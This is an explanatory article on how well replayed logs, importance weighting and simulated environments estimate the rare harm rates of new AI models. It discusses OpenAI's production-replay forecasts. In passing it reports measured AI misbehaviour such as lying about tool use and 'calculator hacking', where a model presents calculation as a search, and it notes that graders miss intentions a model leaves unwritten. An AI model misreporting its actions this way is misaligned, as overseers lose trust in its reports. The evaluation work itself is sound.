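The simplest kind of replay scores the old replies with every weight set to 1, so it measures the old model rather than the new one. In the two-outcome example, it gives a harm rate of 0.00001, which is 100 times too low. A larger log reduces the variance of this estimate but not its bias.

Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, proves a general limit on this error for audits that use fixed responses. Preference datasets are the main target, because they contain a prompt and two ready-made answers and so can't show how often a model would refuse or ask for clarification. If the measure of harm runs from 0 to L_max and both sets of responses have the same prompts, then

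|true harm − audited harm| ≤ 2 · L_max · (total variation distance between the two sets of responses).

The audit is correct for every possible measure of harm only if the two distributions are identical, though it can be correct for a particular measure by chance.

The bound gives little comfort about rare harms. In the example, the total variation distance is 0.00099, so the audited rate is within 0.002 of the true one. That sounds close, but it would allow a harm rate 200 times the audited 0.00001. (For a measure that is never negative, the factor of 2 is unnecessary. The example then reaches the limit exactly, because the whole difference between the models is harm.)

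If the new model writes the final reply, only the earlier turns of the conversation are off-policy, so the reply needs no weight. In the example, about ten of 10,000 fresh replies would be harmful, and the evaluator could count them.

Those earlier turns can still affect the estimate. Suppose the model can give a harmful final reply only if it agreed to a role-play earlier on. The old model agreed in 1% of conversations, the new one would agree in 50%, and after agreeing it would give a harmful reply 0.2% of the time. The new model's true harm rate is 0.1%, but replay from the old conversations gives 0.002%. Weighting each conversation by the ratio for the earlier turns would correct this, but the few conversations in which the old model agreed would each get a weight of 50.

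### OpenAI's replay of production conversations

OpenAI tested this kind of replay in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues), using about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers picked user messages at random, deleted everything after them, and had a candidate model write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking then graded each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. The researchers applied no importance weights to the earlier turns.

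They forecast the rates for GPT-5.4 and later compared the forecasts with the rates in production. They had improved the method after the model's release, but finalised the forecasts before looking at the outcomes. The next table gives the rates for six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
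| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 across all the releases studied. The forecast for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses the web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search, was 21 times too low.

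Replay was best at predicting the direction of large changes. Among categories of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, was correct in 7.

The forecasts did less well when compared with the assumption that rates would not change. For GPT-5.4 they were closer in 11 of 20 categories, but their average score over all categories was no better. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates over three releases. Most of that correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. In the published GPT-5.4 figures, the correlation with the actual rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 for the previous model's rates.

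The direction of the errors is more worrying for safety. Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low.

To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue its own production conversations. No turn is then off-policy, so any remaining error must come from differences between the test setup and the real product. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. They suspect the main cause was a mismatch between the sampling pipeline and the production one, which they have since fixed. Without such differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

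So leaving the earlier turns unweighted did fairly little damage here. But the old conversations came from a closely related model, and Williams and colleagues caution that the results don't show robustness to a sudden change in model capabilities. They tested one reply at a time, and preliminary experiments with several turns brought no meaningful improvement.

OpenAI says the method can't measure harms rarer than about one case in 200,000 messages, and notes that a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for the bias, which would reintroduce importance weights. The method's estimates also depend on the grader, which for some categories reads the model's written reasoning and would miss intentions the model doesn't write down.

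Outsiders can run a weaker version of this test on public data. Williams and colleagues repeated it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In a companion post, OpenAI calculates that the true rate must be about 0.003% or higher for a sample of this size to have a 95% chance of containing at least one case.

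Agents that use tools are harder to replay, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm being studied. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. When the simulator was given the code as it stood at the time and records of earlier tool calls, a judge model asked which of two continuations was real did no better than chance.

### Old human ratings for a new model

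Replay also fails when the measurement is a person's judgement, since a log contains ratings only of the old model's replies. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) studies how well such ratings can evaluate a new model without another human study. In its setting, the old model produced a ranked list of responses to each query, and a person ranked the same responses by preference. The aim is to estimate how often the new model's top response would be the person's favourite.

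Three methods have been adapted to this problem. The first uses a learned reward model to predict what the person would choose from the new model's lists. It doesn't need response probabilities, but it is inaccurate if the reward model is. The second is ordinary importance weighting, and the third is a doubly robust estimate that combines the importance weights with the reward model's predictions.

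Weighting the *set* of responses instead of the ordered list reduces the variance. This assumes that a person's preferences don't depend on the order in which the responses appear. Suppose every list contains the same two responses, A and B. The old model puts B first 10% of the time and the new one 80% of the time. A logged list with B first has a weight of 8, and one with A first has a weight of 0.22. But the set contains both responses under either model, so its weight is always 1. If the person prefers B, every logged query gives the correct answer of 0.8.

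In synthetic tests with seven possible responses per query, the doubly robust estimate with set weights had the smallest error. Ordinary importance weighting was worst when the list contained all seven responses, because they can be ordered in 5,040 ways.

These tests provide little information about rare harms. Bhargava and colleagues suggest estimating a language model's probabilities by taking the most frequent responses to each query and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. A harmful reply that appears once in 100,000 samples would almost never be on that list, and its estimated probability would then be zero.

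### Simulating the environment

A new agent can write its own text, but testing it also requires web pages or other surroundings that respond to its actions. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulator, ADWM, on an old agent's logs. The new agent chooses an action, the simulator generates a compressed version of what the agent would see next, and the two alternate until the task ends. A separate component predicts the reward. The method requires neither importance weights nor the old agent's probabilities, which may be lost if several systems contributed to the log.

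The researchers tested ADWM on four benchmarks, including question answering and shopping on a simulated website. The importance weights of whole runs spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, far too wide a range for any cap to make the estimates reliable. The researchers made worse versions of each new agent by replacing a share of its actions with random ones, then used each method to rank the versions. They scored the rankings by rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect ranking.

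| Method | Mean rank correlation over six tests | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| ADWM | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Self-normalised weights | 0.48 | 0 |
| Learned value function | 0.10 | −0.21 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| Plain weights | −0.61 | −0.90 |

This evidence is encouraging but thin. Five of the six tests ranked only five versions of one agent, and in the weakest of them the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.91 to 1. Distinguishing an agent from a more random copy of itself is also easier than comparing two good agents.

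Estimating a harm rate requires accurate values as well as a correct ranking. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't test whether the predicted values are accurate, that errors can carry over from one step to the next, and that they have no bound on the total error. The simulator replaces the variance of the weights with model error, which running more simulations doesn't reduce, just as more samples don't reduce the bias of a fixed cap. If the old agent never took a harmful action, the simulator was trained without any example of what follows one.

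ADWM also introduces bias by steering its simulated observations towards ones that fit the new agent's likely later actions. In a real environment, what an agent sees next depends on what has happened so far, not on what it will do afterwards. The steering improved the rankings in the tests, but it also changes the environment in which the agent is judged.

### What an evaluator should publish

A single weighted harm rate gives readers no way to tell how much of it comes from the cap. An evaluator should publish the cap, the share of samples it affects, the mean weight before and after capping, and the results at several caps. For the two-outcome example, the expected results would be:

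| Cap | Share of all replies capped | Share of harmful replies capped | Mean capped weight | Lower limit on harm | Upper limit on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001% | 100% | 0.99902 | 0.00002 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.001% | 100% | 0.9991 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 50 | 0.001% | 100% | 0.9995 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The lower limit rises in exact proportion to the cap until the cap reaches 100. When doubling the cap doubles the estimate, the cap determines the estimate. The share of all replies that were capped looks negligible in every row, so the table needs a separate column for the share of harmful replies that were capped.

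The evaluator should also report the number of harmful replies in the log, because if there are none, the lower limit is zero at every cap. Both limits should include sampling error. The evaluator should state how they chose the cap and whether they used separate data to do so. They should also report the old model's sampling settings and the source of its recorded probabilities, since an error in either changes every weight.

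For replay, the equivalent is to publish which model wrote each part of each conversation, how the evaluator selected the conversations, and the lowest rate detectable with that sample. Williams and colleagues went further by registering their forecasts and scoring them against production data. They also disclosed two mistakes in their registered comparison figures, and correcting these made their own method look worse.
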